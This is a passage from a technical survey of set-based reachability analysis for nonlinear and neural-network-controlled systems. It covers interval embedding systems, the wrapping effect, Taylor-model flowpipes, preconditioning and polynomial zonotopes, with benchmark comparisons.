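| Oscillator with rational damping | 1/(1 + x²) | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with switched damping | sigmoid | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | sine | 1.07–1.16 |
| Adaptive cruise control, neural controller | tanh | 1.05 |
| Orbit under gravity | x^(−3/2) | 1.02 |
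| Van der Pol and Duffing oscillators | polynomials | 1.000 |

These gains are far smaller than one might expect from the error table, because both programs enclose part of the set in a box at every step, and the growth this causes soon exceeds the polynomial's error. Part of an earlier, larger gain also came from comparison with a weak competitor. Some closed-loop ratios were 1.33 to 1.38 in the first runs but fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after the authors tightened the Taylor remainders.

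A small gain can still change a verdict. For the oscillator with rational damping, the specification required both coordinates to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and to finish within ±0.5. From one large initial set, the Taylor program lost its enclosure at step 17 and returned "unknown", while the Chebyshev program proved the specification. Splitting the initial set, the usual remedy, would also have worked. The Taylor program succeeded on a similar set after splitting it in two, which took about twice as long.

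On the TORA benchmark's published initial set, the Taylor and Chebyshev enclosures agreed to eight digits. The Taylor program failed only when the set was about 76 times as wide, and the Chebyshev program failed at 102 times. An engineer with small initial sets would therefore gain little by switching from Taylor to Chebyshev.

The theory also predicts where the gain must be small:

- Polynomial equations need no approximation, so the two programs perform the same operations. In 280 paired runs their results were identical to the last bit.
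- The sine, cosine and exponential have no poles. With half-width w, the Taylor error is about w^(N+1)/(N+1)!, and the Chebyshev error is about 2(w/2)^(N+1)/(N+1)!. The Chebyshev error is 2ᴺ times smaller at the same width, but at the same error the interval can be only 2^(N/(N+1)) times wider, which is always less than 2.
- Gravity becomes infinite at a real point, the centre of the attracting body. Any valid set has to exclude that point, so the Taylor disc always covers the set.

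The equations of motion for the competition's car contain only products, a sine and a cosine, so any larger gain there would have to come from the car's neural network.

### Tighter remainders

A program can also keep the Taylor polynomial and bound its error more tightly. The standard method, like Moore's, applies interval arithmetic to the next derivative. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) presents AutoBound, an algorithm that starts from the tightest possible bounds for elementary functions and combines them one operation at a time.

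For eˣ on [−1, 1], the standard method writes the error of 1 + x as e^ξ·x²/2 and lets ξ be anywhere in the interval, so the factor multiplying x² lies in [0.184, 1.359]. The exact factor is (eˣ − 1 − x)/x², which increases with x, so its values at x = −1 and x = 1 give the tightest interval, [0.368, 0.718].

Streeter and Dillon apply the algorithm to eˣ/(2 + x) on the same interval, using the polynomial 1/2 + x/4. The standard recipe gives an error bound of [−2.64, 4.04]·x², and AutoBound gives [−0.14, 0.70]·x², which is eight times narrower. The tightest possible interval is about [0.116, 0.156], so AutoBound's is still much wider than necessary. Whenever AutoBound multiplies two expressions, it has to bound the range of a polynomial, which it does term by term by default.

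AutoBound's error bound shrinks to zero at the expansion point, unlike the constant remainder of a Taylor model. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023) uses this property for optimization. The upper bound equals the function at the current point, so a step that lowers the bound must also lower the function.

Xie and Alanwar calculate several valid remainders for each function and keep the smallest. For the degree-2 Taylor polynomial of 1/(1 + x²) on [−4, 4], this remainder is 967 times smaller than the one from the standard method. Their approach cannot remove the limit set by the function's poles, because the Taylor polynomial's true error is large on such a wide interval.

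For neural networks, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, expand the whole network at once instead of one neuron at a time. Write g for the gradient at the centre c, H for the matrix of second derivatives there, and L for a bound on how fast that matrix can change. An output f then satisfies

f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + (L/6)‖δ‖³.

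The program calculates L layer by layer. On small boxes the cubic term is tiny, and this bound is tighter than one that uses only the gradient. On large boxes the cubic term can dominate, so the program also computes two simpler bounds and keeps the lowest of the three.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on a quadrotor model with six state variables and a tanh network as its controller. The program split the input boxes until the bounds were within a set tolerance of the true values. At a tolerance of 0.01, it needed about 120,000 boxes and took 109 seconds, while an earlier gradient-based method needed 908,000 boxes and took 320 seconds. At 0.001, it needed 435,000 boxes instead of 1.6 million, but took 531 seconds, barely less than the earlier method's 555, because each box took over three times as long as in the earlier method.

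## Moving a box through time and the wrapping effect

An inclusion function for f bounds how fast the state can change, but a safety check requires bounds on the state itself. We can get these with little computation by starting with a box that contains every allowed starting state and moving its faces so that no trajectory can get out.

A trajectory can leave a box only through a face. To leave through the upper face of coordinate i, it must at some moment lie on that face while xᵢ increases faster than the face moves. No trajectory can therefore leave through this face if the face moves at least as fast as the largest rate dxᵢ/dt anywhere on it. States in the interior don't matter because they aren't about to cross, and the rates of the other coordinates only move the state along the face.

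### The embedding system

Let a(t) and b(t) be the lower and upper corners of the box at time t. Write Lᵢ for the face where xᵢ = aᵢ, Uᵢ for the face where xᵢ = bᵢ, and F for an inclusion function of f. The corners then follow the equations

daᵢ/dt = lower end of Fᵢ(Lᵢ, W),
dbᵢ/dt = upper end of Fᵢ(Uᵢ, W),

for each coordinate i. For a system with n coordinates, this gives 2n ordinary differential equations with no uncertainty left in them. They are the embedding system, and a single trajectory of it describes a whole moving box.

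For the competition's car, the left and right faces of the box start moving at the two extremes of the range of initial horizontal velocities. The left face moves left at 0.7754 units per second and the right face moves left at 0.7572, so the box initially widens horizontally by about 0.018 units per second.

Jafarpour and colleagues prove that if the starting state lies in the box [a(0), b(0)] and the disturbance stays in W, then the state lies in [a(t), b(t)] at every later time. They also prove that the minimal inclusion function gives the tightest box that any embedding system of this kind can give.

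The proof treats a single trajectory as a box of zero width. Suppose one box lies inside another and their upper faces in some coordinate are at the same position. The outer box's face contains the inner one's, so the maximum of f over it is at least as large, and the outer face moves up at least as fast. Nested boxes therefore stay nested, and a trajectory that starts in the box stays in it. A looser inclusion function makes the faces move outward faster, so the box still contains the trajectory.

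If a trajectory and a face can move at exactly the same speed, f must also be locally Lipschitz, meaning that on any bounded region its value changes by at most a constant times the change in the state. A trajectory that was a distance δ past the face could then move away from it at a speed of at most a constant times δ. Because this distance starts at zero and grows no faster than a constant times its own size, it stays at zero, and the trajectory cannot cross the face.

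### Faces or the whole box?

A one-dimensional example shows why the equations use only the faces. Take

dx/dt = −x + w,  w in [−0.1, 0.1],  x(0) in [−1, 1].

On the upper face x equals b, so the largest possible rate is −b + 0.1. The embedding system is

db/dt = −b + 0.1,  da/dt = −a − 0.1,

and its solution is b = 0.1 + 0.9e⁻ᵗ, with a = −b. The box shrinks toward [−0.1, 0.1]. It is also exact, because a trajectory that starts at 1 with w always equal to 0.1 follows the upper bound.

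Bounding f over the whole box is also valid, but the largest value of −x + w is then −a + 0.1, reached at the lower end, x = a. Since a = −b, the upper bound obeys db/dt = b + 0.1 and grows as 1.1eᵗ − 0.1.

| Time | Bound on \|x\|, using faces | Bound on \|x\|, using the whole box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 163 |

The growth in the last column again comes from the dependency effect. Lanford's example, in which the width grew by a factor of 1 + h per step, is a step-by-step version of this system without the disturbance. Over many small steps, these factors multiply to eᵗ.

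The box covers disturbances that vary arbitrarily in time, because at each instant its faces move fast enough for every w in W, and the equations do not link the disturbance at one instant to its value at the next. It covers a gust that reverses direction a hundred times a second, or a modeling error that depends on the state, as long as the disturbance stays within W. Neither requires extra variables. Knowing that w is constant does not tighten the box, because the box does not record which value of w led to which state.

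### From Müller's theorem to mixed monotonicity

Jaulin (2026), in *A Muller Approach for Reachability*, traces the idea to a theorem that Müller published in 1927. For decades, people applied the theorem only to cooperative systems, in which raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another. In a cooperative system without disturbances, the lower and upper corners of the box follow trajectories of the system, so two ordinary simulations give the smallest possible box. Müller's theorem also holds for systems that are not cooperative, but applying it to them requires finding the extreme values of f on every face of the box, and interval arithmetic did not yet exist to bound those values.

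Chemical engineers call the method differential inequalities because it compares the derivatives of the bounds with those of the trajectories. According to Shen's *Advances in Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2019), Harrison was the first to observe that interval arithmetic can construct the bounding equations automatically. Any standard differential equation solver can then solve them, using a few times as much computation as simulating one trajectory.

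Control engineers arrived at similar equations by generalizing cooperative systems. A system is mixed monotone if f has a decomposition function d(x, y) that equals f(x) when y = x, is nondecreasing in x and is nonincreasing in y. For example, x₂ − x₃ has the decomposition function x₂ − y₃. The lower corner a then moves at the rate d(a, b) and the upper corner b at d(b, a), with each face's own coordinate held fixed as before. Meyer and Arcak, in *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity*, credit Coogan and Arcak with applying mixed monotonicity to reachability in 2015, and Yang, Mickelin and Ozay with extending it in 2019 to every system with a bounded Jacobian.

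Harapanahalli and colleagues note that the embedding system coincides with the one from 2015 whenever the inclusion function is monotone and thin. The theorem of Jafarpour and colleagues requires neither property, which matters for neural network controllers because the usual bounds on a network are not thin.

### A square that only rotates

The equations

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁

turn every state clockwise around the origin, once every 2π seconds. A square of starting states therefore keeps its size and shape, and after a full revolution it is back where it started. The embedding system is

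da₁/dt = a₂,  db₁/dt = b₂,  da₂/dt = −b₁,  db₂/dt = −a₁.

Subtracting the lower bounds from the upper ones shows that each side of the box widens at a rate equal to the width of the other. If both widths start at v, both grow as v·eᵗ. This growth, called the wrapping effect, makes the box e^(2π), or about 535, times as wide as the true set after one revolution.

The box grows because it contains states that the system cannot reach. A better inclusion function would not help, since each right-hand side contains a single variable and even the natural form gives its exact range, so the equations above already use the minimal inclusion function. If the initial set is the square [−1, 1]², then after an eighth of a turn the reachable set is a square with its corners on the axes, and the smallest box around it extends to ±1.414 in each coordinate. The only reachable state on the right side of that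 box is (1.414, 0), which is moving straight down, so the right side does not need to move at that instant. But the embedding system bounds x₂ over the entire right side, including the unreachable corner (1.414, 1.414), and so moves the side outward at a speed of 1.414. Shen calls this historical dependency. x₁ and x₂ are related because both depend on the same starting state, and a box does not store that relation.

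Methods that work in separate steps have the same problem if they draw a new box after each step. Rotating a square by an angle h and enclosing the result in a new box multiplies the width by cos h + sin h, so the total growth depends on the number of steps.

| Boxes drawn per revolution | Growth in width over one revolution |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 36 | 199 |
| 360 | 480 |
| Continuously moving box | 535 |

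Shorter steps make the enclosure worse here, although they usually make a numerical method more accurate. Splitting the starting square also helps little, because every piece grows by the same factor. About 287,000 pieces would be needed for each one to end the revolution no wider than the original square.

For any linear system dx/dt = Ax, the widths vᵢ of the box satisfy

dvᵢ/dt = Aᵢᵢvᵢ + Σ |Aᵢⱼ|vⱼ,  summed over all j other than i.

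A coordinate's effect on itself keeps its sign, so damping still shrinks the box, but every effect of one coordinate on another counts as widening. If we add damping at a rate k to both coordinates of the rotation, the true set shrinks as e^(−kt), but the box changes as e^((1−k)t), so it shrinks only if k exceeds 1.

Many stable systems are not damped that strongly. Jaulin tried the method on a damped pendulum,

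dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂ + u,

with each starting coordinate known to within 0.01 and u to within 0.0001. The pendulum settles down, but its box bounds diverged within six seconds. Near the resting position, the formula for the widths predicts growth of about e^(0.62t).

The excess in these examples is proportional to the size of the starting set. Jafarpour and colleagues point out that an inclusion function with no excess can still give an embedding system whose error only halves when the starting set is half as wide. The quadratic convergence of a mean-value form for f therefore does not guarantee quadratic convergence of the bound on the reachable set.

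### Turning the box with the set

The obvious cure for the rotating square is to let the box rotate too. Jaulin does this with a change of coordinates that follows one reference trajectory c(t), which starts at the centre of the initial box. Let J(t) be the sensitivity matrix along that trajectory, so that J(0) is the identity and dJ/dt = Df(c)·J, where Df is the Jacobian of f. The new coordinates are

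e = J⁻¹(x − c).

In the rotation example, e never changes, so a box of values for e stays the same size. Converting this box back to x gives the rotating square. In a nonlinear system, e changes only because of the disturbance and the terms of second and higher order in f. The embedding system for e therefore has much less motion to bound, but it must use a centred form so that the first-order terms cancel.

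Jaulin proves that the remaining excess becomes negligible compared with the width of the starting box as that width goes to zero, provided the disturbance is much smaller still. With the new coordinates, the pendulum's enclosure stayed close to the true set over 20 seconds and settled near the resting position.

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, reach the same slanted box by another route, and their version allows other shapes. They describe a set by its faces,

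αₖ·(x − c) ≤ yₖ  for k = 1, …, K,

where the vector αₖ gives the direction of a face and the number yₖ its distance from the centre, in units set by the length of αₖ. An upright box has fixed directions along the coordinate axes. Harwood and Barton had already shown how to move the faces of a polytope with any fixed directions. In the new method, the directions can change as well. The set remains a valid enclosure if each offset grows fast enough to make up for it:

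dyₖ/dt ≥ (dαₖ/dt)·(x − c) + αₖ·(f(x, w) − f(c, w₀))

for every x on face k and every w in W, where w₀ is the disturbance along the reference trajectory. Apart from some technical conditions on smoothness, the directions may turn in any way at all. A poor choice makes the enclosure loose but does not make it wrong.

A good choice is dα/dt = −α·Df(c), which cancels the first-order part of the right-hand side. For a linear system without disturbances, the right-hand side is then zero, so the offsets stay constant. J⁻¹ satisfies the same equation, so if the directions start along the coordinate axes, the polytope is Jaulin's slanted box.

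Adding a disturbance to the rotation shows how well this works:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + w,  w in [−0.1, 0.1].

As the faces turn, their offsets grow at a rate of 0.1·|sin t| or 0.1·|cos t|, which adds up to 0.4 per revolution. A disturbance w can produce exactly this growth by always pushing in the direction x₁ is moving, which increases the swing by 0.2 each half-turn.

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested the polytopes on the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two coordinates that settles into a closed orbit. Their program took 0.0076 seconds to follow a starting set 0.25 wide and 0.0025 high for slightly more than one orbit. For a robot arm with four state variables, they used ellipsoids instead of polytopes. That calculation took 18.6 seconds to cover ten seconds of motion because the program solved an optimization problem at each of its 1,000 time steps. In this form, at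 least, the ellipsoids are too slow for a controller to use while the arm is moving.

### Redundant variables

An upright box can also be kept under control by giving it more information. Shen, working with his adviser Joseph Scott, adds variables that are functions of the existing ones. For instance, in the system

dx₁/dt = −x₁x₂ + x₃,  dx₂/dt = 2x₁x₂,  dx₃/dt = x₁ + x₂,

the new variable y = x₁ + x₂ obeys dy/dt = x₁x₂ + x₃. It adds nothing mathematically, but it tightens the interval bounds in several ways. Two terms merge in the equation for y, which reduces the dependency effect. The third equation becomes dx₃/dt = y, so the bound on y replaces two separate bounds. And before bounding f on a face, the program can discard part of the face where y and x₁ + x₂ cannot agree. Geometrically, bounds on x₁ + x₂ are two slanted faces cutting the corners off the box.

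Conserved quantities are especially useful for keeping the box small. Every solution of the rotation equations stays at a constant distance from the origin, so a state that starts in the square [−1, 1]² is never more than √2 ≈ 1.414 away. This alone limits the box to about ±1.414 in each coordinate, instead of the ±535 it reaches after one revolution without this bound.

Shen used a conserved quantity to bound the states of a well-known predator-prey model with two slightly uncertain growth rates. Standard differential inequalities took 0.002 seconds, but their bounds soon diverged. Adding the conserved quantity kept the bounds very tight for the full ten seconds of model time, and the computation took 0.024 seconds. A published Taylor-model method had given similar bounds in 0.59 seconds.

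Most systems have no convenient conserved quantity, and choosing good extra variables by hand takes insight. Mean-value differential inequalities remove the choice by always adding the state's sensitivities to the uncertain starting values and parameters. Write p for the list of these uncertain quantities, p₀ for its midpoint, and S(t) for a matrix of intervals that contains all the sensitivities at time t. The mean value theorem gives

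x(t, p) ∈ x(t, p₀) + S(t)(p − p₀).

The sensitivities follow their own differential equations, so the program can bound them with moving faces too. At every instant, it uses the formula to trim the faces of the box before bounding f on them. In the rotation example, the sensitivities are the same for every starting state, so S(t) has no width and the formula gives the smallest possible box.

Shen proves that for any particular p, the width of this enclosure shrinks with the square of the uncertainty in p, whereas ordinary differential inequalities achieve only a linear rate. Computing the enclosure requires a larger system of equations, with one sensitivity for every pair of a state variable and an uncertain quantity.

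### A test on an unmanned aircraft

Shen tested the mean-value method on a fixed-wing aircraft with a conventional feedback controller that steers it along a planned curve. The model has seven state variables: three for position, and one each for heading, horizontal speed, vertical speed and roll angle. Each position coordinate can start anywhere within one meter of its planned value, and the other four variables start at known values. The flight lasts ten seconds. Because three starting values are uncertain, the method has to bound 21 sensitivities as well as the 7 states.

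| Calculation | Time (milliseconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated flight | 0.14 | one trajectory |
| Ordinary differential inequalities | 5.8 | bounds diverge rapidly |
| 64 simulated flights | 9.0 | no guarantee between them |
| Mean-value differential inequalities | 16 | tight bounds |

The controller pulls the aircraft back toward its planned path, but ordinary differential inequalities fail to capture this effect, much as they did for the pendulum. The mean-value bounds stay close to the simulated flights, and computing them takes about 1/600 of the flight's duration. By the dissertation's own timings, they take nearly twice as long as the 64 simulations, although Shen describes them as requiring less computation. The extra time is still small given that the bounds cover every starting position instead of only 64.

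The aircraft flew without wind, and the method could not have included gusts because it requires the uncertain quantities to stay constant. When the rotation with a disturbance starts from rest at the origin, a constant push of at most 0.1 never moves x₁ by more than 0.2, but a push that changes direction at the right moments adds 0.4 to the swing on every revolution. Bounds computed for constant pushes would miss most of that motion.

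### Going straight to the final time

Meyer and Arcak avoid repeated wrapping by calculating the final box in a single step. If raising a starting coordinate can only raise a given final coordinate, that final coordinate is largest at the upper end of the starting interval. When the signs of all these sensitivities of final coordinates to starting ones are known, a few simulations from corners of the starting box give the exact range of every final coordinate. Where a sensitivity could have either sign, the method widens the result by the width of the starting interval times the length of the part of the sensitivity's range that has the less likely sign.

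The hard part is bounding the sensitivities over the whole starting box. Interval arithmetic alone gives loose bounds, while sampling the sensitivities at many starting states gives tighter bounds that aren't guaranteed to hold. In Meyer and Arcak's test, an earlier method took 64 samples and then searched twice for values outside the sampled range, but its bounds still failed to contain all the sensitivities. Their new method also samples the sensitivities, then widens the sampled range by a bound on how far a sensitivity can differ from its value at the nearest sample. It gets this bound by using interval arithmetic to bound the second derivatives of the final state.

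The test system was a simple wheeled vehicle with an uncertain position and heading and three unknown constant errors in its motion. Computing the box ten seconds ahead took about 2 seconds with one sample, 5 seconds with 64 and 38 seconds with 729. More samples gave a tighter box, but even 729 samples are only three values for each of the six uncertain quantities. The method also bounds the states only at the final time, so it is enough for the reach check but not for the avoid check.

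## Taylor-model flowpipes

A flowpipe is a sequence of enclosures, one for each short time step, that together contain the reachable states at every time up to the horizon. Taylor models suit this task because a single polynomial can give the state throughout a step as a function of time and starting state.

### A rough box, then a tight one

Moore's original method, from the 1960s, uses a Taylor polynomial in time only. Taylor's theorem gives the state at the end of a step as a polynomial in the step length h plus an error term, which depends on the state at some unknown moment during the step. To bound that term, a program first needs a rough bound on the state throughout the step. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) describes how Moore's method solves this problem in two stages.

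The first stage looks for a rough box B that contains the states during the whole step. If the step starts from the set X, it is enough that

X + [0, h] · f(B) lies inside B.

A box B contains every trajectory over a time step h if a state that starts in the initial set and moves with velocities in f(B) cannot leave B within that time. For dx/dt = −x with x(0) in [0.9, 1.1] and h = 0.1, the box B = [0.79, 1.1] meets this condition, because x decreases at a rate of at most 1.1 in B and so falls by at most 0.11.

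The second stage uses B only in the error term. With a polynomial of degree 2,

x(0.1) = x₀ − 0.1x₀ + 0.005x₀ − x(τ)/6000

for some time τ in the step. Since x(τ) lies in B, the last term is between −0.000184 and −0.000131, so the looseness of B hardly matters.

The dependency effect can still make the enclosure too wide. Bounding the first three terms separately gives about [0.794, 1.016], which is wider than the starting interval, although the true set has shrunk to [0.814, 0.995]. Neher and colleagues note that the widths never decrease in this version of the method. A mean-value form of the polynomial multiplies the starting interval by 0.905 only once and gives [0.814, 0.996]. *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) counts this variant among the best earlier methods for the second stage. Lohner's program AWA and Nedialkov's VNODE-LP both follow the two-stage scheme.

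The first stage uses only the velocity, which limits the step size to about that of Euler's method, however high the degree in the second stage.

The program may also fail to reach the final time. According to Zhang and Yap, most such solvers guarantee a correct answer if they finish, but do not guarantee that they will finish. Zhang and Yap's algorithm always finishes if the solutions exist up to the final time. It refines the time steps and splits the starting box until the boxes covering the final states exceed the true set by no more than a margin the user chooses. For a predator-prey model with both starting values uncertain by ±0.1, it used 1,024 boxes and took about 7 seconds to cover the states two time units later to within 0.01.

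### Guessing the remainder and testing the guess

Taylor-model methods guess a remainder instead of a rough box. They rewrite the differential equation as an integral equation,

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The right-hand side defines the Picard operator P, which turns any candidate trajectory g into another one:

P(g)(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds.

A solution is a function that P leaves unchanged.

Applying P repeatedly to the constant x₀ produces the polynomial. For dx/dt = −x, the first two rounds give

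x₀(1 − t) and then x₀(1 − t + t²/2).

Call the second polynomial p. It has degree 2 in time, and it differs from the true solution by an unknown error. Suppose the program guesses that this error stays within ±0.00021 for every x₀ in [0.9, 1.1] and every t in [0, 0.1]. To test the guess, it applies P to p + e, where e can be any continuous function with values in that interval:

P(p + e) = p − x₀t³/6 − ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds.

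The term −x₀t³/6 lies in [−0.000184, 0]. The integral lies within ±0.000021, because it covers at most 0.1 time units. The result therefore differs from p by an amount in [−0.000205, 0.000021], which lies inside ±0.00021, so the program accepts the guess.

A guess of ±0.0001 fails because the same calculation gives [−0.000194, 0.00001], which extends below −0.0001. This guess is wrong, since the true error reaches −0.000179. A guess of ±0.0002 also fails, because the calculation gives [−0.000204, 0.00002], even though the true error stays within ±0.0002. A failed test therefore does not prove that the guess is wrong.

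If the check fails, the program enlarges the guess and tries again. Doubling the guess from ±0.0002 to ±0.0004 gives [−0.000224, 0.00004], which passes. The program can then use this smaller interval as the remainder and apply P again, which tightens it to [−0.000188, 0.000023].

*Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (Chen, 2015) describes how the tool Flow* carries out these steps. The polynomial stays the same in every round of tightening, so Flow* stores the bounds that depend on it and recalculates only the remainders. For a jet engine model at degree 8, this reduced the running time from 65.7 to 19.4 seconds.

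Enlarging the guess does not always help. With a step of length h, a remainder of ±r passes the test in the example only if

1.1h³/6 + hr ≤ r.

If h is 1 or more, no r satisfies this condition, although the solution exists for all time. The program then has to shorten the step. Flow* can adjust the step automatically, lengthening it by 10% after a success and halving it after a failure. On the Brusselator, this reduced the running time from 15.9 to 4.7 seconds but made the final enclosure about 18% wider in each coordinate. Adjusting the degree instead, with the step fixed, took 5.4 seconds.

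### Why passing the test is a proof

For a fixed starting state, the continuous functions that stay within the guessed remainder of p form a tube around p. If the test succeeds, P maps every function in the tube to a function in the tube. Schauder's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that P leaves at least one function in the tube unchanged. In the one-dimensional version, a continuous curve that runs from the left side of a square to its right side without leaving the square must meet the diagonal.

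A function that P leaves unchanged is a solution of the differential equation. If f is locally Lipschitz, each starting state has only one solution, so the solution in the tube is the one the program must enclose. The test's bounds hold for every x₀ in the starting set, so a single test covers the whole set.

Passing the test also proves that the solution exists throughout the step, which is not guaranteed for nonlinear equations. A solution of dx/dt = x² that starts at 1.25 becomes infinite at t = 0.8, so no guessed remainder could pass the test for a step of that length. Qian and Platzer work through a step of length 1/8 for this equation, with starting values z in [1, 1.25], the polynomial z + z²t and a guessed remainder of ±0.125. Applying P gives a remainder of [−0.047, 0.083], so the guess passes and no solution becomes infinite during this step.

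Another program can check the finished result without repeating the search for a remainder. Qian and Platzer wrote such a checker in the proof language Lean.

### How remainders build up

After one step, the Taylor model of the example gives the state as 0.905x₀ plus a remainder I₁. The simplest way to continue is to carry I₁ forward unchanged, which Neher and colleagues call the naive method. The remainder of the second step must contain I₁ as well as the new errors, so the remainders cannot shrink. In the example they grow by a factor of at least 1/0.9 per step. After 50 steps, the smallest symmetric remainder that passes the test is about ±0.19, while the true set is [0.0061, 0.0074].

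A better way is to treat the whole set at the start of the second step, including I₁, as a new variable z. The second step gives 0.905z + I₂, and substituting z = 0.905x₀ + I₁ turns this into

0.819x₀ + 0.905I₁ + I₂.

The old remainder now shrinks along with the state. After 50 steps, the total remainder is only about ±0.00008.

In several dimensions, a matrix T replaces the factor 0.905. Multiplying a box of remainders by T and enclosing the result in an axis-aligned box causes the wrapping effect, so the remainders can grow exponentially even if the polynomial part is exact. Interval methods have the same problem with their boxes, and Taylor-model methods use remedies first developed for interval methods.

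The parallelepiped method lets the box tilt and stretch with the motion. It stores the set as all vectors Ar with r in a box, and replaces A with TA after each step. The old uncertainty then doesn't need a new box, but the program must multiply each new error by the inverse of A to convert it to the tilted coordinates. The method works poorly if the set shrinks faster in some directions than in others, because the parallelepiped becomes very thin.

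For example, the parallelogram of all points a(1, 0) + b(1, 0.0001), with a and b in [−1, 1], extends to ±2 horizontally. An extra vertical error of ±0.001 changes both a and b by up to 10, so the enlarged parallelogram extends to ±22 horizontally.

Lohner's QR method avoids such thin shapes by keeping the axes perpendicular. It computes the QR factorisation TA = QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is triangular. It then uses Q as the new A, which encloses the parallelepiped in a rotated rectangular box aligned with its longest edge. In the example, this box needs to grow by only about 0.001 on each side to cover the new error.

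Berz and Makino developed two corresponding techniques for Taylor models. Shrink wrapping absorbs the remainder by enlarging the polynomial's coefficients. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with the pair

2 + 4a + 0.5a² + [−0.2, 0.2],  1 + 3b + ab + [−0.1, 0.1],

where a and b lie in [−1, 1]. Multiplying every term except the constants by 1.1125 gives polynomials whose values cover the whole original set, so the program can drop the remainders. Shrink wrapping has the same weakness as the parallelepiped method, because it also uses the inverse of the linear part. It also blurs the record of where each state came from, since a given value of a no longer stands for exactly the same starting value.

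Preconditioning splits the Taylor model into a left model and a right model. The left model describes the current set as a simple shape, such as a rotated box, in coordinates y that range over [−1, 1]. The right model gives y as a function of the initial state, with a remainder. The program integrates only the left model over the next step. It then QR-factorises the linear part of the result, keeps the rotation Q in the left model and moves everything else, including the remainder, to the right model. Finally, it rescales y to fit [−1, 1] again.

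Neher and colleagues compared these techniques on three linear systems, each with three variables starting in [0.999, 1.001], and aimed to reach t = 100. "Succeeds" means the method reached t = 100 with a tight enclosure. The other entries give either the time at which the program stopped or the size of its final bound on the first variable.

| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
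| Interval, upright boxes | succeeds | stops at 76.5 | stops at 85.5 |
| Interval, parallelepipeds | stops at 52.6 | succeeds | stops at 75.2 |
| Interval, QR | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Taylor model, naive | ±4 × 10²² | ±8 × 10³⁶ | ±9 × 10⁴³ |
| Taylor model, shrink wrapping | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | succeeds | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| Taylor model, QR preconditioning | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Neher and colleagues had expected the naive Taylor model to succeed on the contracting system and could not explain why it failed. The one-dimensional example suggests that it failed because the Picard test bounds the size of every effect on the remainder and ignores its sign, so even damping makes the remainder grow. By this reasoning, the remainders of the three systems would grow by factors of about 10³⁵, 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵⁷. These factors match the table if all three remainders started at about 10⁻¹³.

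### When the polynomials pay off

In a linear system, a box of starting states remains a parallelepiped, so Taylor models have no advantage over Lohner's method. In the rotation test, Taylor models needed 3,546 steps where AWA needed 449, partly because of the settings used.

The true set can bend if the system is nonlinear, but the interval methods above enclose it in convex shapes. Neher and colleagues tested this with the equations

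du/dt = v,  dv/dt = u²,

where u started within 0.05 of 1 and v within 0.05 of −1. AWA and the Taylor-model program COSY INFINITY gave similar enclosures at first, but AWA's soon grew rapidly and the program gave up at t = 3.75. COSY INFINITY continued to t = 6.

Chen compared VNODE-LP with Flow* on a predator-prey model run to t = 4 and found that the size of the starting set matters most. With exactly known starting values, VNODE-LP was faster and more accurate than Flow*. With an uncertainty of ±0.05 in each value, VNODE-LP took less than a second to bound the number of prey within an interval of width 0.206, while Flow* took 8.9 seconds and achieved a width of 0.077. With ±0.1, VNODE-LP failed even at its highest degree, while Flow* achieved a width of 0.157, again in 8.9 seconds.

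Splitting the starting set can make the interval method work, but slowly. For a weight swinging on a spring, with four state variables and a large starting set, VNODE-LP again failed on the whole set. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gave bounds comparable to those of Flow*, but the calculation took 1,218 seconds, compared with 532 for Flow*.

### Approximating the equations instead of the solution

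The tool CORA builds on a different approach. Conservative linearisation replaces f, during each time step, with its linear Taylor expansion around a point c near the middle of the set. It then adds a set L that contains every possible error of the expansion:

dx/dt ∈ f(c) + A(x − c) + L.

Here A is the Jacobian at c. Linear equations have an explicit solution, and L acts like an unknown disturbance. The program bounds L with the Lagrange remainder, which depends on where the states are during the step, and the states in turn depend on L. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (Althoff, 2013) resolves this circularity with another guess and test. The program guesses a bound on L, computes the states, calculates the errors possible for those states, and enlarges the guess until it contains them.

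The weakness of linearisation is that L depends on the size of the set. For dx/dt = x² with x in [0.9, 1.1],

x² = 1 + 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)²,

so L has to contain [0, 0.01]. Shortening the time step does not shrink this interval. If L is too large, the program has to split the set and continue with several smaller ones.

Althoff's remedy, polynomialisation, also keeps the quadratic terms. The program calculates (x − 1)² at the start of the step from the starting state and treats only its change during the step as unknown. This change is at most about 0.0026 in a step of length 0.01 and at most about 0.00024 in a step of 0.001, so shorter steps reduce the error even for a large set. If f is not quadratic, the program also adds a Lagrange remainder for the cubic and higher terms.

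The quadratic terms bend the set at each step, and a convex shape would lose that curvature. Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes to represent the bent sets. The table shows how much this helped on a nine-variable biological model of aging.

| Method | Sets in parallel at the end | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation, ordinary zonotopes | 98 | 18,316 |
| Polynomialisation, ordinary zonotopes | 6 | 4,121 |
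| Polynomialisation, polynomial zonotopes | 1 | 1,180 |

Bounding the Lagrange remainder with a slow interval library took about 95% of the time in the last row, so a faster implementation could have widened the gap. On the Van der Pol oscillator, polynomial zonotopes followed a full cycle without splitting in 23 seconds, while the version of Flow* available at the time took 46 seconds and was about as accurate.

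### Disturbances that change with time

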